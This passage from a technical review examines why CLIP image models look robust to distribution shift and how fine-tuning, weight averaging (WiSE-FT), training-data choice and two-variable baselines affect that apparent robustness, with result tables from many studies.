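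The team then tested real networks on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% on the ID tests and 59.3% on the OOD tests, compared with 82.9% and 66.2% for linear probes. LP-FT did better than both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. A CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder shows how strongly the result depends on the shift:

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
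|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 69.7% | 46.4% | 70.6% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.7% | 71.5% | 40.5% | 52.4% | 27.8% |

Fine-tuning beats linear probing on ImageNet-V2 but trails it by 18 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. This fits the theory, since ImageNet-V2 contains little that ImageNet lacks. The theory also assumes good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network on one of the other datasets, fine-tuning beat linear probing on the shifted test as well, by 71% to 66%.

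The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution (ID) images by an average of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution (OOD) images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas in the linear model the OOD features would not move at all in directions absent from the training data. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) moved both by about a twentieth as much, so it may help mainly because it changes the network less.

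### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a remedy that takes a few lines of code. WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) fine-tunes CLIP in the usual way and then averages the result with the original model, weight by weight:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

θ₀ contains the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned model's, and α is a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1. If a certain weight is 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, then α = 0.5 sets it to 0.25. The averaged network is the same size as the original and just as fast.

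The table gives results for the largest CLIP model. The five shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The values in the last column come from applying the ImageNet-V2 line given above to the published accuracies.

| | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNet-V2 | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 70.5% | +5.8 points |
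| Linear probe | 85.2% | 72.6% | 75.8% | +0.3 points |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% | −0.1 points |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | +1.8 points |

Choosing between the two original models by coin toss for each image would give 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifts. The averaged network exceeds both figures by more than five points and is more accurate than either model on both measures. On ImageNet-V2, it recovers only part of zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness but is nine points more accurate than that model, which matters more to users.

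Wortsman and colleagues report a gain of 4 to 6 points over prior work on the five shifts. That range matches the differences between their best average, 77.4%, and OpenAI's results of 73.3% for zero-shot CLIP and 71.8% for its linear probe. The 77.4% is slightly inflated because they chose α using the shifted test sets. With α fixed at 0.5, the gains are 3.6 points over zero-shot CLIP and 5.1 points over the linear probe.

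Averaging also made the result less sensitive to training settings. For a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points, which tuning on ImageNet alone would not have revealed. On six other shifts, WiSE-FT improved on plain fine-tuning by 1.7 points (on a CIFAR-10 reproduction) to 23.2 points (on one of the video sets), and lost at most 0.3 points on the corresponding in-distribution tests. It also worked for ALIGN, BASIC and a classifier pretrained on JFT. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to language models, to keep a model's answers to mathematics problems varied as fine-tuning makes its first attempt more accurate.

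The reason averaging works is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a banana 9 for "banana" and 5 for "lemon", while the fine-tuned model scores it 6 and 7. The averages are 7.5 and 6, so the averaged model predicts "banana", as the more confident zero-shot model did. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

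This argument does not apply to a whole network, because its output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually produces a network that performs no better than chance. Networks that share part of their training can often be averaged safely, as here, but nobody has fully explained why.

The averaged models also gave researchers a graded series of networks for studying what makes CLIP robust. In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues studied 33 mixtures of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights from three CLIP networks. They used the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phases carry most of the information about edges and outlines. The team measured how erratically each model's predictions changed as they gradually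 replaced part of one image's phases with another's.

Among the CLIP mixtures, this measure explained 97% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-A and 96% on ObjectNet, compared with 42% and 48% for ImageNet accuracy. Mixtures with steadier predictions tended to be more accurate. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet accuracy was about as good a predictor as any. But among 33 models without CLIP's pretraining, the relationship was weaker and reversed, with more erratic models tending to be more accurate. The CLIP mixtures also come from only three networks, so they are far from 33 independent cases. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and found no single measure that worked best throughout.

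### Damaged features or narrow gains

There are two competing explanations for why fine-tuned models return to the trend. Fine-tuning may destroy features that worked on shifted images, as Kumar and colleagues' theory implies. Or it may leave those features intact and raise ImageNet accuracy through patterns that are useful only on ImageNet.

Linear probes are the best evidence that fine-tuning's gains are narrow. They leave CLIP's features unchanged, yet its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 still disappears. The Gaussian model from the previous section may explain why. In that model, a classifier is above the line because its weights happen to point partly along the direction of the shift. Training on ImageNet turns the weights towards whatever separates ImageNet's classes, so the part that points along the shift shrinks relative to the rest. The classifier improves on both tests but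 falls back to the line. This would also explain why Andreassen and colleagues saw effective robustness fall while OOD accuracy rose, and why trying to keep a network from forgetting its pretraining task did not help.

The probe gained 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, which contains entirely new photographs, so its benefit extends beyond ImageNet itself. What it learned seems to help with photographs collected the way ImageNet's were, and to be useless or mildly harmful for sketches and renditions.

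Narrow gains cannot account for all of the lost robustness either. In the WiSE-FT experiments, training a linear probe lowered CLIP's accuracy on the five shifts by 0.8 points. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered it by 4.8 points, but raised ImageNet accuracy by only one point more than the probe did. The extra loss must involve changes to the features. It is not clear that Kumar and colleagues' mechanism explains this loss, because the mechanism depends on a poor initial head, and Wortsman and colleagues started from the zero-shot classifier, which is already a good one.

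The training loss may matter too. *Finetune like you pretrain* (FLYP; Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned ImageNet's labels into captions and continued training both encoders with CLIP's original contrastive loss. Averaged over seven shifted sets, FLYP was 4.2 points more accurate than standard fine-tuning and over a point more accurate than LP-FT. It also improved ID accuracy. Updating both encoders does not seem to explain the gain by itself, because doing so with the standard classification loss did worse. When a batch contains several images of one class, FLYP's loss treats their captions as wrong answers for each other, but correcting this apparent flaw also reduced accuracy. Goyal and colleagues conclude that matching the pretraining loss helps for reasons that are poorly understood.

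### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds that plain fine-tuning makes CLIP less robust. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that performance drops severely on both shifted images and classes absent from the fine-tuning data. It adds a constraint to FLYP that preserves the geometric arrangement of CLIP's image and text vectors. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that with longer training, CLIP fits ImageNet more closely but performs worse on shifted data. The paper proposes a loss function to prevent this, but so far only the paper's own tests support the claim that it works.

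*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder:

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% | 47.6% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 73.0% | 49.6% | 71.4% | 48.1% |

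Plain fine-tuning again ends up only 0.2 points above the ImageNet-V2 line. WiSE-FT and FLYP recover most of what plain fine-tuning loses, but for this smaller CLIP model, neither gets back to zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A. With the largest CLIP model, WiSE-FT had exceeded zero-shot accuracy on all five shifts. All four models in the table misclassified nearly all adversarially altered images.

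*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images often did worse than standard CLIP under natural variation. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), whose title and idea come from Goyal and colleagues, reports that keeping CLIP's pretraining recipe during adversarial fine-tuning improves robustness across datasets and domain shifts.

These fine-tuning studies mostly start from CLIP, so there is less evidence about newer models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* found that SigLIP2, a more recent image-text model from Google, was consistently more robust than CLIP under natural variation. But the tests mostly kept the image encoders frozen and trained small additional layers on top, so they do not show whether SigLIP2 would keep its advantage after fine-tuning the whole network.

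## Which ingredient of CLIP caused the departure

CLIP differed from ImageNet classifiers in several ways at once, so its results alone could not show which difference had lifted it above the line. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues tried to separate five candidates:

- the size of the training set
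- the training distribution, meaning where the images came from
- language supervision in training (captions instead of class labels)
- language at test time, in the form of prompts
- the contrastive loss

They left out network architecture because OpenAI had already found that it made no difference to CLIP's robustness.

### Captions for ImageNet's own photographs

To test language supervision, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and text written by the images' owners. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, and a 2011 release of the full collection lists the web address of every image. They kept the Flickr addresses for the competition's 1,000 classes, retrieved the text, and removed profanity and any image outside the usual training set. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images with titles, descriptions and tags. One photograph of a payphone, for example,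 is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The class name appears in the text for 94% of the images.

They then trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, using the same ResNet-50 image encoder. They also trained classifiers on fractions of the data, which allows a comparison at similar ImageNet accuracy:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
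|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| CLIP, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

Interpolating between the two small classifiers gives the expected accuracy on each shifted test set for a model that scores 31.5% on ImageNet. The CLIP model scores 1.0 to 1.4 points below this expected accuracy on three of the test sets and about two points above it on ObjectNet. Training on captions was therefore not enough to reproduce OpenAI's result.

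All accuracies in this range are low, which might hide a real advantage. But CLIP models trained on other data show a clear one at similar ImageNet accuracy. Jonathan Crabbé, Pau Rodríguez and colleagues measured several in *Interpreting CLIP*, all with a ResNet-50 encoder. The last two columns below come from applying their baseline, logit(shifted) = 0.76 · logit(ImageNet) − 1.49, to their rounded accuracies:

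| CLIP's training data | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 28% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| YFCC-15M | 32% | 18% | 11% | +7 points |
| CC-12M | 36% | 27% | 13% | +14 points |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60% | 44% | 23% | +21 points |

The loss, the encoder and the use of language are the same in every row, but the sources and number of images and the style of the captions differ.

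Two further experiments tested language supervision under more favorable conditions. Fang and colleagues trained a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions against the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve. They also replaced the captions with templates such as "a photo of a payphone". This raised accuracy to 50.5%, so the photo owners' captions had made the task harder. The model again stayed near the trend.

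### A robust classifier without a text encoder

The team also ran the reverse test, keeping the web images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP rises above the line when trained on this dataset.

They started from a Vision Transformer trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that alters each image in two ways and teaches the network to match the two versions. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier, labeling each image by searching its caption for the names of ImageNet classes. A photo whose caption mentioned a church, for example, was labeled "church". They discarded images whose captions named no class or more than one, which left 1.7 million images in 953 classes.

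This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all of YFCC-15M scored 37.9% and 19.9%, respectively. Their effective robustness was similar, so a model does not need a text encoder to depart from the linear trend.

However, the classifier still got its labels from captions, and it relied on the SimCLR stage. Without that stage, the team's classifiers reached at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison. Because SimCLR is also a contrastive method, the experiment cannot rule out the contrastive loss as the cause of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues therefore also tested existing networks pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three methods that learn from images without labels. All had little or no effective robustness. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, did somewhat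 better, though still far worse than CLIP. The team had no explanation for MAE's result.

### Prompts and dataset size

Fang and colleagues tested more than 100 prompt variations on a trained CLIP model. They used OpenAI's templates, bare class names, and class names surrounded by random words, and varied the number of templates from 1 to 80. Some choices raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. The same thing happened when they mixed CLIP's answers with random guesses, a method that Miller and colleagues had excluded from their conjecture.

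The main evidence against dataset size as the cause comes from the earlier subsampling experiments of Taori, Miller and their colleagues, which covered only the reference training sets. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence on web data. CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs, half from YFCC and half from LAION, followed almost the same line as models trained on the study's full set of 30 million pairs from the two sources.

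### What the elimination leaves open

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors play "a small or non-existent role". The experiments are good evidence that the images matter most. Adding language to ImageNet's photographs did not improve robustness, while a classifier with no text encoder did well on Flickr images.

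Changing one ingredient at a time can miss interactions, though. Language might add nothing when the images are all ImageNet photographs but help when they are more varied. Experiments on ImageNet-Captions cannot test this because all its images have passed ImageNet's selection process.

"Training distribution" is a broad answer, since YFCC differs from ImageNet in its subjects, photographers, image styles and how often each kind of object appears. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to greater diversity, but they did not measure diversity or vary it separately from the other differences. They also point out that language still matters in practice, because captions made it possible to train on hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them.

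### Six sources of web images

If the images are what matter, the next question is which ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on six sources: YFCC, LAION, CC-12M, RedCaps (12 million posts from 350 Reddit forums), the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and WIT (5 million images from Wikipedia). They used at most 15 million image-text pairs from each.

No source was best on every test. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, while RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock were well ahead on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources produced the same linear trend. Wikipedia's images, though carefully curated, did not necessarily beat sources with very little filtering.

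Mixing the sources did not combine these strengths. The model trained on equal parts of YFCC and LAION fell on a line between those of the two sources, and the line moved smoothly from one to the other as the proportions changed. Models trained on a mixture were always less robust than models trained on the better source alone. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave the same line as training one model on the mixture. This offers a way to predict, with little compute, how adding a new source would affect robustness.

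### Why mixing dilutes robustness

Nguyen and colleagues explain the dilution with a model much like the Gaussian one from Miller and colleagues. There are again two classes, but now the training source and both test sets each have their own direction (θ for the source, θ₁ for the standard test and θ₂ for the shifted one). An example with label y = ±1 is y times the direction of its dataset, plus noise. A linear classifier trained on the source learns θ with some random error. With many dimensions, its accuracy on test set i satisfies

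Φ⁻¹(accᵢ) = k · rᵢ · cos(θᵢ, θ)

Here rᵢ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise in test set i. The factor k depends on the amount of training data, how noisy the data are, and the training method. Because k is the same for both tests, it cancels when one probit is divided by the other:

slope = r₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / ( r₁ cos(θ₁, θ) )

Adding more data from the same source increases k and moves the classifier up its line, but the slope can change only if the data comes from a source with a different direction.

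Mixing sources A and B in shares w and 1 − w gives the average direction wθ_A + (1 − w)θ_B. The length of θ cancels in the slope, leaving a ratio of two quantities that are linear in θ. As long as training on each source helps the classifier on the standard test, the mixture's slope is therefore a weighted average of the slopes for A and B and cannot exceed the larger of the two.

Take an invented case with two dimensions, equally strong signals in both tests, θ₁ = (1, 0) and θ₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Source A has direction (1, 0) and source B has (1, 0.4):

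| Training source | Slope | Shifted accuracy at 70% on the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 62.3% |
| Equal mixture | 0.76 | 65.5% |
| B | 0.92 | 68.5% |

A linear classifier has only one direction, which must be a compromise between the sources. A deep network could in principle learn separate features for each source, and the theorem does not rule this out. The evidence that real CLIP models also compromise comes from the experiments, which used at most 30 million pairs. Dilution also concerns only the slope, so a model trained on a larger mixture can still be more accurate on both tests.

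The same theoretical model may explain why LAION works as well as it does. If a fairly robust model selects the training examples that agree with it, the slope of a new model trained on them moves towards its own. LAION's makers used CLIP in roughly this way, discarding pairs with an image-text similarity below 0.3. The theorem applies only if CLIP is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered web pages, and Nguyen and colleagues had not tested whether it is.

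### Mixtures of image styles

Dilution seems hard to reconcile with the idea that diversity makes CLIP robust. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled the variety of the training images. They began with ImageNet-Captions and other mostly photographic data, then added pictures from DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object as clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They used the same model throughout and kept the training sets comparable in size. Each experiment used one fixed set of test images, all in a single style and from a fixed group of classes.

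For sketches, the results were as follows:

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| No other styles | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

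Adding training images in four other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, even though the training data included no DomainNet sketches. Adding sketches of some DomainNet classes then lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of labeling any sketch as one of the classes sketched in its training data, which were wrong but available answers in the test. When they instead added sketches of classes that were not available as answers, accuracy rose by 8.8 points.

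These results are compatible with dilution because the two studies use different comparisons. Kempf and colleagues started from photographs, a poor source for learning to recognise sketches, and added better sources. Nguyen and colleagues compared each mixture with its best ingredient. Kempf and colleagues also found that some styles helped far more than others and that a few slightly reduced accuracy. Added images seem to help when they have something useful in common with the test images, which greater variety makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. The experiments used base datasets of about 0.5 to 10 million images, much smaller than OpenAI's.

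### The loss function again

In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) dispute the claim that the loss and the labels hardly matter. They trained classifiers on web images with the standard cross-entropy loss and labels taken from captions, much as Fang and colleagues had. When trained on LAION or CC-12M, these classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP-style models trained on the same source, but they were always less robust when trained on YFCC.

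The YFCC result appears to contradict Fang and colleagues, whose classifier matched CLIP on YFCC. One likely reason is that their classifier had a SimCLR stage, which let it learn from all 15 million images, while caption matching alone keeps only a fraction of them.

The choice of training images affects robustness even when the loss stays the same. A CLIP-style model trained on 2 million random YFCC images scored 11.9% on ImageNet and averaged 5.4% on the shifted sets. One trained on 2.2 million images whose captions named an ImageNet class scored 16.7% and 10.8%. The caption filter changes which images the model sees, so the improvement is equally an effect of the training distribution, although Feuer and colleagues count it as an effect of the labelling strategy.

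Most of these models have low accuracy, and Feuer and colleagues warn that a trend among weak models may not hold for strong ones once the loss changes. They therefore built CaptionNet, a group of datasets with only 100 ImageNet classes, on which a classifier can do well with few images:

| Training data | Images | Classifier, standard test | Classifier, shifted tests | CLIP-style, standard test | CLIP-style, shifted tests |
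|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 124,000 | 80.1% | 33.3% | 57.4% | 21.7% |
| + OpenImages | 259,000 | 83.4% | 39.5% | 57.5% | 25.1% |
| + OpenImages and LAION | 713,000 | 83.3% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| ImageNet images + 3.9 million from YFCC, mostly of other classes | 4.1 million | 55.3% | 17.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

From the first row to the third, the classifier gained 21 points on the shifted tests but only three on the standard one. It was trained on fewer than a million images, with no text encoder and no contrastive loss. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, scored 90.0% and 70.7% on the same tests. This result strongly supports the view that varied images make a model robust, although the paper reporting it disputes part of the case for that view.

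In the last row, millions of images of other classes, with noisy text, made the classifier much worse and the CLIP-style model better. Testing one ingredient at a time could miss this interaction. Classifiers also learned nothing when trained only on the LAION or YFCC portions of CaptionNet, whereas CLIP-style models reached about 40% on the standard test. The loss therefore determines whether a model can learn from images with messy captions.

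Kempf and colleagues report that adding styles also made their supervised classifiers more robust, but these remained less robust than CLIP throughout. Citing other studies, they suggest that CLIP benefits from richer captions, but they did not test this. Their captions for DomainNet images were templates containing only the class name and sometimes the style, so any richer captions must have been those of the photographs.

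The choice of images has the largest and most consistent effect under both kinds of loss. But the claim that everything else contributes almost nothing holds only for the combinations that Fang and colleagues tried.

### What robust models have in common internally

Crabbé and colleagues looked for signs of robustness inside trained networks by examining the last layer of 39 image encoders, including 16 robust zero-shot CLIP models. In many of the robust encoders, a few of the numbers that represent an image were far larger than the rest. Researchers had previously seen these "outlier features" in language models.

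To detect them, the team used kurtosis. For a vector h with d entries, mean μ and standard deviation s, it is

(1/d) Σᵢ [ (hᵢ − μ) / s ]⁴

Kurtosis is about 3 when a vector's entries are normally distributed. It raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power, which makes it very sensitive to extremes, so a vector with 99 zeros and a single 10 has a kurtosis of 98. Many robust CLIP models had values well above 3, while supervised ImageNet models and CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions stayed close to it. When zero-shot weights were mixed with fine-tuned ones, kurtosis and effective robustness largely rose and fell together.

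This does not show that outlier features make a model robust. Some robust models lack them, and fine-tuning removes them faster than it removes robustness. In CoCa, another image-text model, fine-tuning cut kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6, but effective robustness fell only from 24 points to 14. Crabbé and colleagues did not add or remove outlier features to test their effect on robustness. They suggest that large and varied training data produce both the features and the robustness, which would make the features a useful sign of robustness but not a cause of it.

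The models trained on ImageNet-Captions also helped the team reject the explanation that CLIP models are robust because they represent more visual concepts. The team counted how many of 1,197 labelled concepts (textures, objects, scenes and so on) it could detect along single directions in each model's last layer. Robust CLIP models represented more distinct concepts than supervised models, but two of the three ImageNet-Captions models also represented many concepts without being robust. The team therefore thinks that language supervision leads models to represent more concepts.

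The last layer may also be the wrong layer to examine. Kempf and colleagues studied the one clear failure they found, on quickdraw doodles, where CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen drawn that way but only 1.7% of those from other classes. In the final layer, the representations of doodles were separate from those of pictures in other styles. Removing every mention of style from the training captions brought them closer together, but accuracy on the classes CLIP hadn't seen as doodles fell to 0.7%. In earlier layers, the network still processed doodles differently and shared fewer of its important neurons between doodles and other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model has to share this intermediate processing across styles to generalize, although they too observed the lack of sharing and did not manipulate it.

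## Whether the departure is a gain in robustness or a change of training data

After researchers traced most of CLIP's lead to its training images, they had reason to ask whether the lead was robustness at all. ImageNet's training data resembles its test set but not a collection of sketches. Web training data, however, may include millions of sketches, and ImageNet's photographs are a narrow and slightly odd selection by comparison.

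### How the choice of ID test set changes the ranking

Shi and colleagues tested what happens when ImageNet is not the reference. They first plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on ImageNet for 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the captioned Flickr images that Fang and colleagues had used. Except at very low accuracies, the YFCC models were above the line for ImageNet models, as expected from earlier work. They then replaced ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on images held out from YFCC. The ImageNet models were now mostly above the line for YFCC models, although the models and their ImageNet-V2 scores had not changed.

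Each group of models looks robust when the ID test comes from the other group's training data. A model scores lower on an ID test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower OOD accuracy for it and its effective robustness rises. For example, two hypothetical models might both score 48% on a shifted test. The one trained on ImageNet scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on web photographs, while the one trained on web data scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on web photographs. When ImageNet is the ID test, accuracy falls by 2 points for the web model and 22 for the ImageNet model, and these drops are reversed when web photographs are the ID test.

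The problem also arises without captions or CLIP. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers lay above the line for models trained on CIFAR-10. In a similar comparison by Shi and colleagues, ImageNet models averaged 3.9 points of effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 when CIFAR-10 was the only in-distribution test, but only 0.6 points when the baseline also used their ImageNet accuracy.

### A baseline with two variables

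The new baseline predicts OOD accuracy from accuracy on two ID test sets, one for each source of training data:

β(x, y) = expit( w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b )

Here x is accuracy on ImageNet, y is accuracy on held-out web images, and w₁, w₂ and b come from a linear regression. On logit axes the fit is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted accuracy.

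With w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the formula predicts 48% for both invented models, so neither is more robust than the other.

Fitting a plane requires models whose two accuracies vary independently. Shi and colleagues trained networks on 5% to 50% of each dataset, and on mixtures of ImageNet with 15 million image-text pairs from either YFCC or LAION. The LAION comparison used 107 models, 56 of them trained on mixtures.

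YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so the team labelled the web test sets automatically by matching tags (YFCC) or text (LAION) to class names, much as Fang and colleagues had. They kept 50 images for each class with enough matches, which gave 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408.

The second variable made the most difference on renditions and sketches:

| Shifted test set | R², ImageNet accuracy only | R², both accuracies | LAION models' effective robustness, ImageNet only | LAION models' effective robustness, both |
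|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |

When the plane replaced the single line, the LAION models' effective robustness, averaged over the four sets, fell from 5.96 points to 0.00, and the YFCC models' fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The single-line figures understate the original gap with ImageNet models, because Shi and colleagues fitted the line to all the models, whereas most earlier work had fitted it to ImageNet models only. Against that line, ImageNet models averaged −5.05 points in the LAION comparison, so the two groups were 11 points apart, compared with 0.02 points under the plane. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust, in this sense, than standard classifiers.

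### How far the two-variable result reaches

The plane was fitted mostly to small, weak models, and the best evidence for it comes from much better models that were not used to fit it. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 models use a different architecture and were trained on LAION-400M, which has about 27 times as many image-text pairs as the team's own LAION training set. Measured against the prediction from ImageNet accuracy alone, their effective robustness was 39.8 points on ImageNet-R and 38.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. Measured against the plane, it was 7.5 and −1.3 points, and the average over all four test sets fell from 22.6 to 1.3.

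OpenCLIP's remaining 7.5 points on ImageNet-R are harder to dismiss, because the plane's average error on that test set was only 1.3 points for the models used to fit it. Either the OpenCLIP models have robustness that the two ID accuracies do not capture, or the plane becomes inaccurate so far above the accuracies it was fitted on. Testing this would require training many large models on controlled data mixtures, which is expensive.

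WiSE-FT and SLIP are also difficult cases. WiSE-FT, which averages zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, kept 4.7 points of effective robustness on average for LAION-pretrained models, and 10.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch. SLIP, which combines CLIP's loss with SimCLR's matching of altered images, kept 3.2 points on YFCC. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from either result, because it is unclear what the "training distribution" of an averaged network is, or whether SimCLR's altered images count as a new distribution.

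The two-variable baseline also changes the assessment of ordinary fine-tuning. When the baseline uses ImageNet accuracy alone, the team's fine-tuned LAION models are slightly below the line, at −1.3 points. When it uses both accuracies, they are at +2.0, a little above the zero-shot models. But earlier experiments found that a larger CLIP model became less accurate on renditions after fine-tuning, and that loss of accuracy does not depend on the baseline.

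The web test sets also have weaknesses. Their labels come automatically from captions, and a photograph whose caption mentions a church may show a wedding party. Models trained on captions may have learned to give the answer the caption suggests, which would make their measured accuracy on web images too high relative to that of ImageNet classifiers. Shi and colleagues say human labelling could produce better test sets, but consider the automatic labels good enough to give reasonable results. Their method also needs a sample of each model's training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's, so the method cannot be applied directly to the model whose results started the dispute.

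A more basic objection is that controlling for web accuracy may remove the ability one is trying to measure. For an ImageNet classifier, captioned web images are themselves a shifted test. Suppose that, at equal ImageNet accuracy, web models are one logit better than ImageNet models on both sketches and held-out web images. A single formula using web accuracy then predicts the sketch accuracy of both groups, so every model has an effective robustness of zero. This would happen whether web training had taught the models to recognise objects under all sorts of conditions or the models had simply trained on a lot of sketches.

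The good fit therefore shows that web accuracy and OOD accuracy rise together, but not why. At least for the models tested, it does rule out the version of the claim for CLIP in which language supervision or the contrastive loss makes a model better at unfamiliar images than its accuracy on both kinds of familiar image suggests. Such a model should be well above the plane, and the CLIP models mostly were not.

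*Interpreting CLIP* replies to Shi and colleagues. It accepts that no model stands out when YFCC is the reference, but keeps ImageNet as its own reference because most zero-shot CLIP models clearly stand out there. It also looks inside the networks, both for outlier features and for "privileged directions", which are directions among the image features that strongly affect the class scores and along which the features are unusually large. All the robust zero-shot CLIP models had such a direction, and fine-tuning weakened it. This confirms that web-trained networks differ internally from ImageNet classifiers, which Shi and colleagues never denied. Some non-robust models also had privileged directions, so these are a less reliable sign of robustness than outlier features.

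### Copies of the test images

The other doubt is that the shifted test sets may no longer be out of distribution for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, as Shi and colleagues note. In the simplest case, the training data would contain the test images themselves.

When OpenAI released CLIP, it checked whether the training data contained copies of test images. For each of 35 datasets, it ran a duplicate detector and compared CLIP's accuracy on the whole test set with its accuracy on the images that had no near-copy in the training data. The median overlap, meaning the share of test images with a near-copy, was 2.2% and the average was 3.2%. Nine datasets had no detected overlap. Removing the copies rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The copies raised accuracy most on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with an overlap of 12.1%, where the estimated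 gain was 0.6 points. ObjectNet could not overlap with the training data, because its images appeared after OpenAI had collected that data.

The team could not check how many copies the detector had missed among 400 million images. Copied images may also be easier or harder than the rest, which would distort the comparison. Even so, copying would have to be far more common than the detector found to explain leads of 35 to 50 points on sketches and renditions.

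### Close relatives of the test images

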